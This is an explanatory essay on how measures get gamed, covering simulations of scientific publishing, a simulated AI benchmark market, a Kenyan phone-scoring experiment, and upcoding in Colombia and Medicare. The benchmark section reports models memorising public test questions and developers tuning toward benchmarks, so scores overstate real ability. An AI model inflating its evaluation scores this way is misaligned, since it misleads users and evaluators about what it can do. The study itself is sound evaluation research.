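In an invented example, every lab runs six experiments a year. A careful lab publishes four positive results and gets two null results that no journal will publish. On average, 3.6 of its four papers are true. A hasty lab uses looser methods, which its members learned in good faith where they trained. It gets the same four positive results plus false positives from the other two experiments, so it publishes six papers. Each lab's share of the next generation of labs is proportional to the number of papers it publishes.

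| Generation | Hasty labs | Papers per lab | True findings per lab | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 4.2 | 3.6 | 14% |
| After 6 | 56% | 5.1 | 3.6 | 30% |
| After 10 | 87% | 5.7 | 3.6 | 37% |

The measure rises by more than a third while the goal does not change. Nobody in the example responds to an incentive, so a model of best responses would predict no change. A modeller who looks only for deliberate gaming would miss this kind of decline, and appealing to researchers' honesty would not stop it. Smaldino and McElreath observe that statisticians have issued guidelines on good practice for decades without solving the problem, and they think it more useful to remove the rewards for poor methods.

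If careful labs in the example could publish their two null results for equal credit, both kinds of lab would have six papers and hasty methods would stop spreading. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (2019) adapts the model to examine how common or prestigious negative results would have to be for this remedy to work, since allowing labs to publish them achieves little if they earn less credit than positive ones.

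The 2016 paper also reported that replication, in which labs repeat one another's studies, doesn't stop the decline. Other papers repeated this finding, including *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility of the biomedical scientific process as a whole* (2018). In a 2023 correction, Smaldino and McElreath explained that their code mistakenly used the initial replication rate for every lab instead of the lab's own rate, so a lab's willingness to replicate couldn't affect its success. Other researchers exposed the error when they rebuilt the model independently for *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (2023). The 2016 paper's conclusions still held after the correction, but for seven years one of its graphs had shown results from a different model than the one described in the text.

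### A simulated market for AI models

The most elaborate simulation here concerns *benchmarks*, the standard tests that AI companies use to compare their models. Benchmark scores influence which model customers choose, where investors put money and what developers work on next. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates this market for 40 monthly rounds with six kinds of actor.

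| Actor | What it does | What it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Six AI developers | Divide a budget among research, safety and product | Scores, news, their own market share, a rough signal of their users' needs |
| One evaluator | Tests the models and publishes scores | The results of its tests |
| 51 groups of customers | Choose a developer | Scores, news, their own experience |
| One regulator | Issues warnings, audits and sanctions | Scores, market shares, safety incidents, news |
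| Four types of funder | Give money to developers | Scores, market shares, incidents, the regulator's actions, news |
| One news outlet | Reports on the market | Scores, incidents, announcements, the actions of funders and the regulator |

Each developer's model has a true ability between 0 and 1 in each of six dimensions: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and *agentic* work, which means using tools to carry out tasks with many steps. A benchmark's score is a weighted sum of these abilities plus noise, and the evaluator publishes each developer's best result so far. Thirteen benchmarks are in use by the end of a run. No actor that makes decisions can see the benchmarks' exact weights or the true abilities. Developers can see each other's scores but not each other's budgets.

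A developer has to guess what a benchmark rewards. The developer starts with a rough idea and corrects it each month by comparing its score with the one it expected. If it scored better than expected, it concludes that the benchmark gives more weight to the developer's strengths than it had thought. It then directs its research budget by these guesses, with a weight of 80%, and by what its users need, with a weight of 20%.

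This matters because the benchmarks and the users want different things. The table gives the average weights.

| Dimension | Benchmarks | Users at the start | Users at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.26 | 0.18 | – |
| Coding | 0.18 | 0.13 | – |
| Communication | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Safety | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The users' weights change because organisations make up a growing share of the market. Dave and colleagues measure the consequences by the gap

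gap = published score − matched satisfaction

Satisfaction is also a weighted sum of true abilities, but with the users' weights. "Matched" means that users count for more if their needs resemble what the benchmark tests, so doctors' satisfaction counts for more than programmers' on a medical benchmark. A positive gap means that the benchmark overstates what users get.

The developers have no instructions to game anything, but a gap can arise simply because they pursue a distorted measure, as the branch manager does in the multitask model. The simulation also includes rivals, funders who favour success and customers who leave after bad news, and these make individual runs very unpredictable. In 50 runs, one developer's final market share ranged from 7% to 81%, depending a good deal on when its first critical safety incident occurred.

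### What private test questions changed

Evaluators often keep questions secret so developers can't train on them. Dave and colleagues compared five arrangements: all benchmarks public, a mixture, all partly private, all fully private, and a control that keeps the public weights but reports results as a private benchmark would. They ran each one 50 times with fixed rules determining every decision and ten times with a language model making the main decisions.

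In the simulation, a private benchmark publishes results only every three months and weights the six dimensions differently from its public version. The different weights stand for several real effects. A developer's model may have memorised public questions or practised their format, or the private questions may test a different mix of skills. Dave and colleagues based the size of the difference partly on earlier research, in which some models scored up to 16 percentage points higher on public questions than on new ones of the same kind.

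In the language-model runs, moving from all public to all private brought the gap closer to zero on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and instruction following. In the rule-based runs, the gap shrank on nine. The direction of the change differed between the two sets of runs only on a test of resistance to attacks, where both changes were small.

The clinical reasoning benchmark shows why keeping a benchmark private can backfire. It mainly tests knowledge, but the 13 benchmarks together reward reasoning more, so developers improve their models' reasoning. The private version shifts some of the weight from knowledge to reasoning. This raises the models' scores without making them any better for doctors. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model's ability is 0.70 in reasoning and 0.55 in knowledge, and each benchmark tests only these two.

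| Benchmark | Weight on knowledge, public → private | Score, public → private | Satisfaction | Gap, public → private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 75% → 55% | 0.59 → 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Advanced maths | 15% → 35% | 0.68 → 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.08 → 0.05 |

In both cases the private version gives less weight to the benchmark's main subject. This lowers the score if developers are strong in that subject and raises it if they are weak.

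The control keeps the weights unchanged to test whether late or noisy reporting could explain the result. The next table shows how often the gap widened compared with the public version.

| Benchmarks | Private, language-model runs | Private, rule-based runs | Control, language-model runs | Control, rule-based runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three that widened | 100% | 96–100% | 50–70% | 40–68% |
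| The other ten | 0% | 0–76% | 40–70% | 42–62% |

In the control, each benchmark's gap was about as likely to widen as to shrink, so the changed weights caused the pattern. Dave and colleagues also ran two other language models three times each per arrangement, and the gaps again shrank on the benchmarks where they had been largest.

In another check, they scored the models that developers had built by the end of the rule-based runs with both sets of weights. Changing the weights alone accounted for 93–96% of the change in the gaps, so secrecy hardly affected what the developers built. The experiment therefore shows what happens when private questions test a different mix of skills, but it is weak evidence on whether secrecy discourages developers from training for the test, which is the usual reason for keeping questions private.

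Since satisfaction doesn't depend on the benchmark's weights, the change in a gap is close to

developers' abilities × (private weights − public weights)

summed over the six dimensions. Somebody who knew the final abilities could do this sum without a simulation. The abilities at the start of a run give the wrong direction for three of the 13 benchmarks, because developers haven't yet specialised in what the benchmarks reward. The simulation's contribution is to predict that specialisation. A simple statistical model fitted to the runs also recovers 97% of the variation in the changes, but Dave and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the differences in weights are fixed for each benchmark and explain most of it.

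Dave and colleagues also acknowledge how much they had to assume. They set the benchmarks' weights by hand, along with the direction in which private versions differ. When they added a test of expert knowledge to the opening set, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs, though the gap for instruction following always did. The users' exact needs are also a judgement, and counting only the users who care most about safety would reclassify four of the 13 benchmarks. The simulated market has no new entrants, and nobody has tested the result on real leaderboards. Dave and colleagues present the result as a source of hypotheses. It suggests that evaluators could check, before making a benchmark private, whether the private questions reward the same skills as the public ones.

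### Language models as actors

With rule-based actors, the modeller has to decide in advance what each one will react to. A language model can read a month's headlines, scores and announcements and respond to something nobody wrote a rule for. Dave and colleagues use a language model to simulate the developers, funders and regulator, and keep fixed rules for customers, news and scoring. Each month the language model receives a description of a developer's situation in plain words, decides whether to spend more or less in each area, and writes down its reasons.

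Those reasons sometimes show behaviour that the rules leave out. When scores did not change under delayed reporting, all three language models attributed this to the delay and advised against overreacting. The rule-based developers can't reason this way because their rules don't distinguish private benchmarks from public ones. But both kinds of developer produced nearly the same pattern of gaps, so for this question the language models made the decisions easier to interpret without changing the answer. Both kinds of run calculate scores in the same way, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

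Critics doubt that such actors can stand in for real ones. Reviews that Dave and colleagues cite find that language models tend towards an average personality and usually vary less than people do. This is a serious defect in a model of gaming, because differences between people determine how much information a score loses. When researchers used language models to repeat classic experiments on people, some simulated participants were unrealistically accurate. A language model's training data may also include descriptions of Goodhart's law, and the model may reproduce the outcome they describe. To reduce this risk, Dave and colleagues gave the companies fictional names and kept words such as "gaming" out of the instructions. These steps can't remove what the model learned in training, and they don't show how developers would behave if they deliberately tried to beat the private tests.

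Results also depend on the language model and on chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned safety incidents in about 62% of its planning decisions, Claude Opus 4.6 in 33% and GPT-5.5 in 21%. In a separate test, the researchers announced midway through each run that a cheap rival had caught up with the leaders. In the first run, four of the five established developers raised their research share by 3 to 9 percentage points. In three further runs, the changes ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 4. The developers cited the news in their stated reasons every time, so a modeller who read only the first run could have found a convincing explanation for a response that didn't recur.

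More runs would help with chance, but a language-model run costs one or two dollars, about a thousand times as much as a rule-based one, so there were ten language-model runs per arrangement instead of 50. More runs can't show that the actors resemble real companies. That would take predictions about real events, which Dave and colleagues acknowledge they don't have. In the meantime, it makes sense to run simple rules alongside the language models and look closely at any disagreement. They found one when they let the evaluator sell developers extra attempts at its tests. The market became more concentrated in the rule-based runs and less concentrated in the language-model runs, but there were only two language-model runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

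## Measuring how costly gaming is

Every model so far has taken the manipulation cost as given. In the pass-mark example, we assumed that a point costs 1, and in simulations the modeller chooses how strongly actors respond. A real lender has to estimate the cost, and its ordinary data don't contain it. Records from before a rule existed show how people use their phones when nothing depends on it, while records from afterwards combine natural behaviour with gaming. If the later records show that borrowers make 26 calls a week on average, the lender can't tell from them whether borrowers always made 26 or used to make 20 and added six.

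To separate the two, researchers have to vary the reward and observe what people do. Björkegren and colleagues did this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya, then used the results to build scoring rules, which they tested. They know of no earlier study that took a rule that accounts for gaming from estimation to use on real people.

### The quantity to estimate

Their model extends the formula for gradual rewards, in which a person shifts a feature by βγ, to many behaviours at once. The rule pays β₁ for each unit of the first behaviour, β₂ for each unit of the second, and so on. Shifting her behaviour by m, a list with one number per behaviour, costs a person ½m′Cm. Here C is a square table of costs, with a row and a column for each behaviour. Her best response is

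observed behaviour = natural behaviour + C⁻¹β

With a single behaviour, the shift is simply β/c.

The diagonal entries of C give the cost of changing each behaviour alone, and the off-diagonal entries describe how changing one behaviour affects the cost of changing another. Suppose two behaviours each have a diagonal entry of 2, and the entry linking them is −1, so that doing more of one makes the other easier. A reward of 3 for the first behaviour then raises it by 2 and the second by 1, even though the second earns no reward. If the linking entry were zero, the same reward would raise the first by 1.5 and leave the second unchanged.

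To allow for differences between people, the model divides all of C by each person's gaming ability. The model therefore can't represent someone who is good at faking texts but bad at faking calls. But the researchers need only one number per person, instead of a separate cost for each of the 64 behaviours they studied.

### Paying for one behaviour at a time

Kenya suited the experiment because lenders there already score people on their phone use. In 2018, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid out small sums instead.

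Participants installed an app, Smart Sensing, which recorded more than 1,000 features of how they used their phones. Each Wednesday it offered them a new challenge, and a week later they received their earnings by mobile money. In control weeks, the payment didn't depend on phone use. In other weeks, the researchers drew one behaviour and one price at random for each participant. A typical challenge offered 12 shillings, about 12 US cents, for every incoming call that week, up to a total of 250 shillings. Some prices were negative, so a participant started with a larger sum and lost a little of it with each call or text.

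Without the random draw, the comparison would be misleading, because people who make many calls may differ in other ways from people who make few. If chance decides who gets 12 shillings a call and who gets 3, the two groups would have made the same number of calls on average without the offer, so any difference in their calls is a response to the payment.

The estimates then come from four comparisons:

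1. A participant's average behaviour in control weeks gives her natural level.
2. The change in a behaviour when it earns money gives its cost. If each extra shilling per call adds two calls a week, the cost is one half.
3. The change in the *other* behaviours during the same week gives the spillovers.
4. Whether a participant responds more or less than the model predicts, across the different behaviours she was paid for, gives her gaming ability.

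One statistical procedure carries out the last three steps together. It includes a penalty that pulls weak responses towards zero, which pushes the corresponding costs towards infinity.

### What the payments revealed

The table shows some of the estimated costs and the shift they imply for a person with a gaming ability of 1.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Extra units a week for each cent of reward |
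|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in her contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different people who text her | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Variation in texts sent from one weekday to the next | 28 | 0.04 |

A participant can change the number of texts she sends about 30 times more easily than the number of calls she receives. Most of the ranking matches common sense. Texts cost less than calls, and a participant can make a call on her own but needs somebody else's help to receive one. The variation in her texts is about 800 times harder to change than their number. Some of that difference may arise because the request is harder to understand, since "send more texts" is a much simpler instruction than "send an uneven number of texts".

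I trust the order of the behaviours more than the numbers. In a simple comparison of weeks with and without payment, paying a cent per text added 24.5 texts, but the standard error was 16, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice as large. The evidence that people respond to payment is strong when all the behaviours are considered together.

The largest estimates are even less reliable. After the experiment, Björkegren and colleagues found that their software had settled on an inferior solution, so they re-estimated the costs with a better search. The cost of sending a text stayed at 0.03 and the cost of making a call fell from 0.59 to 0.48, but the cost of adding a second to the average evening call rose from 19 to 19,761. A figure that large is best read as meaning that the experiment could detect no response, which is useful to know about a behaviour but doesn't measure its cost.

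The experiment couldn't reliably measure most spillovers. Paying participants for missed incoming calls also increased the number of texts they sent, possibly because they were texting friends to ask for a call. But only 5.4% of all possible spillovers were statistically significant at the 5% level, about what chance alone would produce, so the researchers set them all to zero when they built their rules. Spillovers may still exist, but measuring thousands of them takes far more data than measuring 64 costs.

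Differences between people were easier to find. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found gaming 9% easier than the rest. Somebody at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as somebody at the 10th, so technical skill leaves most of the variation unexplained. The data also gave some support to the assumption that each person has a single gaming ability, which multiplies how far they shift every behaviour. If that is right, behaviours that are easier to shift on average should also vary proportionally more between people, and the relationship was nearly proportional.

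Hidden differences in people's ability to game matter a great deal for prediction. Björkegren and colleagues checked how well different versions of their model ranked the disclosed rules by accuracy. A version that left out these differences did no better than assuming that nobody would game. Adding a moderate amount of hidden variation improved the ranking, but adding too much made it worse again. This fits Frankel and Kartik's theory, and it means that a study which measures only the average response misses the variation that makes rules less accurate.

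### Ordinary and gaming-aware rules, secret and disclosed

In the last part of the experiment, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they had a target trait, such as being a high earner or intelligent. The researchers randomly varied the target trait, the kind of rule and how much participants knew about the rule. The ordinary rules came from LASSO, fitted to behaviour in control weeks. The gaming-aware rules used the estimated costs to predict how people would respond. Under secrecy, participants knew only the target and the maximum reward. Under disclosure, they also saw the formula in plain words and could test different amounts of calling and texting on a calculator with sliders.

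These are the two rules for income, in cents per call or text:

| Behaviour | Ordinary rule | Gaming-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Texts sent | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Texts received | +0.07 | – |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | – | −0.12 |

Given the estimated costs of gaming, a typical participant would send 11 fewer texts a week under the ordinary rule, but only three fewer under the gaming-aware rule. The gaming-aware rule keeps most of its weight on calls, which are harder to change.

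Participants who didn't know the rule tended to guess wrong. Across all targets, when the rule was secret, 61% of the estimated shifts in behavior went against what it rewarded. In the income challenge, for instance, people seem to have sent more texts even though the rule rewarded fewer. When the rule was disclosed, 75% of the shifts went in the rewarded direction. Many of the individual estimates are imprecise, but the contrast suggests that secrecy worked mainly by misdirecting people's effort.

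The next table gives the average error over eight targets. The error is the typical gap, in dollars, between what a rule paid and what it would have paid if it had known the person's true income, intelligence and so on. (It is the square root of the average squared gap.)

| Rule | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Gaming-aware | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Disclosure raised the error of the ordinary rules by 23%. An institution that switched from a secret ordinary rule to a disclosed gaming-aware one would see its error rise by 9.3%, from 3.78 to 4.13. The gaming-aware rule's error is 11% higher when the rule is disclosed than when it is secret.

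These figures are from October 2025, and the online appendix of August 2026 repeats all four errors. People also quote older versions of the paper, which give different figures. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, reported that disclosure cut performance by 17% for ordinary rules and 6% for gaming-aware ones.

| Version | Cost of disclosing an ordinary rule | Cost of disclosing and switching to a gaming-aware rule |
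|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 23% | About 8% |
| July 2023 | 17% | Less than 8% |
| October 2025 | 23% | 9.3% |

The fieldwork ended in January 2020, so the changes must come from the analysis. In all three versions, a gaming-aware rule removes more than half of the cost of disclosure.

It is much less certain how far the 23% would carry over to another system. For income alone, disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by under 4%, and the difference between the two disclosed rules could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495). Across all targets together, the difference is probably not due to chance (p = 0.021). However, Björkegren and colleagues preferred targets for which the two kinds of rule differed noticeably, which they acknowledge favours targets sensitive to gaming. The rules also had little accuracy to lose in some cases, since phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in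 income or intelligence.

One check in the appendix supports the gaming-aware rules but casts some doubt on the estimate of how much disclosure increases error. It leaves out anybody who had earlier earned money for one of the single behaviours in the rule, because those people had practised and their responses had helped to estimate the costs of gaming. When the rules are disclosed, the errors hardly change, at 4.68 for the ordinary rules and 4.11 for the gaming-aware ones. When the rules are secret, they rise to 5.12 and 4.41, so disclosure appears to help. Leaving people out can't increase the total squared error, so the rise must come from the averaging, in which a rule with only a few participants left can count as much as any other. The rise is probably noise, but it shows how much the measured effect of disclosure depends on the secret rules used for comparison.

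For most of the final phase, the gaming-aware rules used in the field relied on a slightly wrong distribution of gaming ability. According to the final estimates, the median rule still captured 90% of the improvement a correct one would have achieved.

A designer who has measured the costs of gaming can estimate how much disclosure will raise error before disclosing anything. The model predicted that switching to a disclosed gaming-aware rule would raise error by $0.36, and the actual rise was $0.35. For ordinary rules, it predicted a rise of $4.12, nearly five times the actual $0.86. The model ranked the two kinds of rule correctly, so a designer could have used it to choose between them. But its estimate for ordinary rules was too inaccurate to help decide whether the ordinary rule was bad enough to be worth replacing.

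### Cheaper ways to get the costs

Few institutions can run a smartphone experiment for half a year. The appendix of August 2026 looks at three less demanding methods.

The first method needs only one observation per person, which suits a lender whose customers apply once. Without a control week for each person, it compares people who happened to face different prices. To test it, Björkegren and colleagues kept one randomly chosen paid week for each participant, estimated the costs, and repeated this many times. The average estimates had a correlation of 0.9987 with the full estimates.

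That is only partly reassuring, because the costs run from 0.03 to many billions. Over such a range, two sets of numbers can correlate almost perfectly and still differ on the behaviours a designer cares about. The lender would also have just one draw, not the average of many. Single draws varied so much on whether technically skilled people game more easily that the lender could learn almost nothing about it from one.

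The second method is for a rule already in use, where there is no record of anyone's natural behaviour. The lender keeps its rule but varies the weights slightly at random. Suppose its borrowers make 26 calls a week when each call adds 3 to their score's value, and 28 when each adds 4. Each unit of reward then adds two calls, so the existing reward of 3 accounts for six of the 26 calls, and the natural level is 20. This estimate assumes that the effect is the same all the way down to zero, but the lender has observed behaviour only at 3 and 4. If the first unit of reward has a bigger effect than the fourth, the natural level is lower than 20. The researchers warn that this method depends more heavily on the model being right, and it still requires randomly changing the weight on every behaviour in the rule.

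The third method is to ask people for predictions. Thirteen experts, including development economists and computer scientists, and 158 online workers in the United States predicted how Kenyans would respond. One question was how many texts a typical person, who sends 55 a week, would send if she earned $0.02 for each. Online workers got a bonus for each prediction close to the experimental result, and the most accurate expert won $50.

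Their answers correlated only 0.30 with the experimental costs. A call was about 14 times as costly to shift as a text in the experiment, but only 1.4 times as costly in the survey. The formula that turned answers into costs may partly explain the mismatch. It divides the reward by the predicted change, with a tiny minimum change to avoid dividing by zero, and averages the results over respondents. A respondent who expects no change in texts therefore counts 20,000 times as much as one who expects 20 more. Because the average mostly reflects how many people expected no response, a median would probably have been better.

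Even so, the survey was somewhat useful. The table gives the errors that the experimental model predicts for disclosed rules. It includes another cheap approach, fitting an ordinary rule using only the half of the behaviours that are hardest to change.

| Rule | Income | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.88 | 4.988 |
| Ordinary, harder half of behaviours only | 3.60 | 4.991 |
| Gaming-aware, costs from the survey | 3.64 | 4.989 |
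| Gaming-aware, costs from the experiment | 3.59 | 4.975 |

The survey recovered about four fifths of the gain that the experimental costs would bring for income and none of it for intelligence, where the whole gain is only about one cent. The target payment for intelligence was $10 for people who scored above the median on a test and nothing for everyone else, so a rule that ignored phones and paid everyone $5 would have an error of 5. None of the four rules improves on that by more than 1%. The intelligence result is therefore poor evidence against surveys, and the income result is only one case in their favor.

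For income, dropping the easier half of the behaviours did better than using the survey, even with no costs in the rule. A designer would still need to know which half is easier, and here the experiment showed that. The survey correlated only weakly with the experiment, which suggests that intuition might not identify the easier half. All the figures in the table are predictions from a model that takes the experimental costs as true, which gives the last row an advantage.

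Björkegren and colleagues mention that market prices could also be used to estimate the cost of gaming. If a text costs a cent to send, nobody will send extra texts to gain half a cent each, and a modeller who knows the price can also predict what happens when the phone company changes it. They didn't test this approach, and it wouldn't capture the time and effort involved.

### Where the estimates stop applying

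The stakes were small, with participants earning about $3.50 to $4 a week on average under the disclosed rules, and never more than about $10. The average is close to the size of a typical Kenyan digital loan at the time, $4.80, so the measured costs may suit that market. They are less likely to suit one where gaming pays enough for people to specialise in it. A cost per extra call doesn't describe, for example, the fraudster who spent months studying a lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

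Each challenge also lasted less than a week before participants faced a different one, so the estimates measure first reactions. Over several months, people might find easier methods and teach them to their friends, which would lower the costs. They might also get tired of making calls they don't want to make, which would raise the costs. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

Participants couldn't improve the underlying outcome by gaming the measure, because calling more people for a week doesn't make anybody richer. The April 2020 version of the paper notes that the model leaves out behaviours that affect the outcome. A modeller could use the same kind of experiment for a score that rewards saving or studying. The experiment would show how far the measure moves for a given reward, but the modeller would need separate evidence, such as later repayments or exam results,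 to show how far the goal moves with it.

Quadratic costs imply that doubling a reward doubles the response, and for positive rewards this was roughly true. People responded less to penalties, though the researchers tested few of them. The weaker response is a problem for the income rules, because much of the gaming predicted under them consists of sending fewer texts. One online worker in the survey pointed out a different problem. If a call costs 4 cents a minute and earns 2 cents a second, it makes sense to call a friend and leave the line open all day. The response then jumps from nothing to the maximum once the reward exceeds the price of the call, instead of growing steadily with the reward. The app's cap on earnings would have hidden most of this jump.

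The disclosed rules were also unusually easy to follow, because they used at most three behaviours so that participants could read them on a small screen. Many real scores combine hundreds of features, and publishing one of those might change behaviour less because few people could work out how to respond. The estimates may also be a poor guide to rules with a cut-off, because payment in the experiment rose smoothly with the score, so it measured only how people respond to a little more money for each call.

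## Finding the other inputs

A lender that has repeated the Kenyan experiment knows what it costs borrowers to shift each behaviour. To predict their best response, it also needs to know what a better score is worth to them, what they believe about the rule and how likely they are to get caught. It also has to know how well the score served its purpose before anyone gamed it in order to judge the result.

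| Input | What it feeds | Where to get it | What to do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal, read without the measure | The error, and the split between gaming and improvement | Random audits, later outcomes, surveys with nothing at stake | Predict only the measure, or try several assumed links to the goal |
| Value of the reward | How far people will go | Payment formulas, price differences, what people pay for coaching | Vary the ratio of reward to cost, which is usually what drives behaviour |
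| Error before any gaming | The starting point | Data from before the launch, or a rebuilt copy of the rule | Run the rule for a while with nothing at stake |
| Beliefs about the rule | The rule that people respond to | Interviews, and the direction in which people shift | Compare full knowledge with none |
| Detection rates | The expected gain from gaming | Planted cases, or two separate checks | Find the rate at which the best rule changes |
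| Speed of learning | How fast the response builds up | Dated scores from before and after a rule change | Run a fast and a slow version |
| How often the designer updates | Retraining | The record of past changes | Assume a plausible interval, then try a longer one |
| Harm to third parties | The designer's objective | Places lost, higher premiums or prices | List who loses, and count people before money |

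Sometimes a payment formula gives the value of the reward directly. Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people and some people with disabilities, pays private insurers more for sicker members. In a worked example from KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), adding a diagnosis of morbid obesity to a 73-year-old man's record raises the insurer's payment for the year from $10,943 to $12,911.

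An algorithm can make large errors before anyone games it. Kenya's new public health insurance charges households a percentage of the income that an algorithm predicts from their answers about things like the roof and the toilet. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes how journalists obtained details of the formula through information requests, rebuilt the model and found that it overcharged the poorest and undercharged the wealthiest. This can happen even when everyone answers truthfully, because a prediction that accounts for only part of the variation in income puts most people too close to the average, so it guesses too high for the poor and too low for the rich. A modeller who started looking only after the launch might take the low charges for rich households as a sign that they were hiding what they owned.

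Detection rates are hard to measure because nobody has a list of the people who got away. Two separate checks on the same cases can give an estimate. Suppose the first check finds 60 people gaming and the second finds 50, with 15 on both lists. The second check caught a quarter of the first check's 60. If it also caught a quarter of everyone else who is gaming, its 50 finds are a quarter of the total, so about 200 people are gaming. The real number is higher if both checks tend to catch the same clumsy cases.

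The amount that audits recover can't replace this calculation. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that federal auditors found almost $180 million in overpayments to two private Medicare plans over two years. That figure doesn't show how much exaggeration the auditors missed, or how other plans behave.

### Measuring the goal

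The goal is the hardest input to get, because designers usually adopt a measure when the goal is slow or expensive to observe. They can still observe the goal for a few people.

One way is a random audit. If an aid agency visits 400 randomly chosen recipients out of 10,000 and finds that 100 aren't poor, then about 25% of all recipients aren't poor, give or take four percentage points. Visiting the 400 most suspicious recipients would probably recover more money, but it would reveal little about the other 9,600. The agency also has to visit some rejected applicants, since a sample of recipients can't show how many poor people the rule missed. The visitors need to look at living conditions, because rechecking the phone records would only repeat the original measurement.

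A lender can find out whether a loan was repaid without visiting the borrower, but it has to wait. If it retrains every three months on whether people repaid within a year, it always learns from borrowers who applied at least four versions of the rule ago. It could use missed first payments as an early sign, but then it would also need to check how closely that measure is linked to the goal.

Another problem with late outcomes is that they exist only for the people the rule accepted. Suppose 400 people apply to an employer, and half send a letter tailored to the job. She hires everyone who sent a tailored letter, plus 40 others whose past work impresses her.

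| Letter | Applicants | Good workers among applicants | Hired | Good workers among those hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored | 200 | 120 (60%) | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Plain | 200 | 60 (30%) | 40 | 24 (60%) |

The employer sees only the last column and concludes that a tailored letter doesn't predict quality, but among all applicants it doubles the chance that somebody is a good worker. She could discover this by also hiring 40 of the 160 rejected applicants at random. About nine would be good workers, which suggests 36 in the whole rejected group and 60 among everyone with a plain letter. The other 31 or so would be bad hires. If she can't accept that many, she knows only that between 24 and 184 of the 200 plain-letter applicants were good, and a modeller should run the model at several points in that range.

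A second measure works as a check only while nobody gains or loses money by it. An aid agency could compare its phone-based score with a survey of what people eat, since applicants have no reason to lie about their meals if the answers don't affect their payments. Once the agency bases payments on both, a person who wants to look poor has a reason to shift both. The two measures may then agree because the same people gamed them, which would falsely reassure the agency. For the same reason, a survey that can't affect anyone's payments may be more accurate than an audit that can, unless the auditors look at something people can't hide.

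### A poverty score in Colombia

Colombia used a score to determine who got benefits, and it also ran surveys that had no effect on benefits. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) analysed the records of about 18 million people in urban areas whom municipalities interviewed between 1994 and 2003. A formula turned each family's answers about things such as housing, utilities, education and income into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance.

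The central government explained the formula to municipal officials sometime after July 1997. From 1998, clearly more people scored just below the cut-off of 47 than just above it, a pattern economists call *bunching*, and the difference grew until 2003. Camacho and Conover calculated scores from national household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose answers did not affect benefits. Those scores showed no jump at 47, so changes in real poverty are unlikely to explain the bunching.

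A modeller can use bunching to estimate how many families moved across the line. Suppose a smooth curve would put 100 families at each score from 45 to 50, but the records show 130 at each score from 45 to 47 and 70 at each score from 48 to 50. In that case, about 90 families moved.

This count leaves out anyone who ends up far below the line. Records from one Colombian municipality show interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31, and these people add nothing to the jump at 47. Camacho and Conover found such cases by looking for families whose answers almost exactly matched another family's in the same municipality and month. They flagged about 415,000 people, 97% of whom were below the cut-off, compared with half the people in the 1993 household survey. The method catches only careless manipulation, since it would miss an official who varied the answers.

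The 45,000 people came from different neighbourhoods but had the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry person, which points to officials rather than applicants. The jump at the cut-off also points to officials, because it was larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral election had been close. There is weaker evidence that the jump was smaller where more people read newspapers. Many of those gaming the system were probably after votes, so a modeller who asked families how hard it was to hide a television would have been studying the wrong people.

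People's beliefs about the rule also mattered. In the early years, many people thought that having an interview was enough to qualify, so local politicians held unusually many interviews around elections, especially before the one in 1997. A model that assumed everybody understood the rule would have predicted falsified scores but not the extra interviews.

### Diagnosis codes in American Medicare

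About half the people in Medicare are in private Medicare Advantage plans. The government pays each plan a sum per member that rises with the member's *risk score*, which depends largely on recorded diagnoses. In traditional Medicare the government mostly pays doctors for the services they provide, so they have much less reason to record every condition. Scores from traditional Medicare can therefore serve as the measure that has little effect on payment.

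Comparing the two groups directly would be misleading, because people who choose private plans differ from those who don't. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, avoided this problem by tracking the average score of everyone in a county, across both kinds of Medicare, as the private plans' share changed. Suppose the average is 1 when everybody is in traditional Medicare, and private plans add 0.1 to the score of each person who joins. The county's average is then 1.02 when 20% of people have joined and 1.04 when 40% have. If healthier people join, that affects each group's average but not the county's. The method assumes that the county's health isn't changing at the same time.

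Geruso and Layton estimate that people in private plans had risk scores 6–16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. Part of this difference may come from better record-keeping rather than gaming, because doctors in traditional Medicare may leave out real conditions. The unpaid measure shows how far the reward moved the scores, but somebody would have to examine patients to find out which scores were more accurate.

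MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, published the latest detailed official estimate of the overpayment in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026). It projects that Medicare will spend $76 billion (14%) more on private-plan members in 2026 than it would on the same people in traditional Medicare.

| Source of the difference | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Members who would cost less than their scores predict | +57 |
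| More diagnoses on record | +22 |
| Everything else | −3 |
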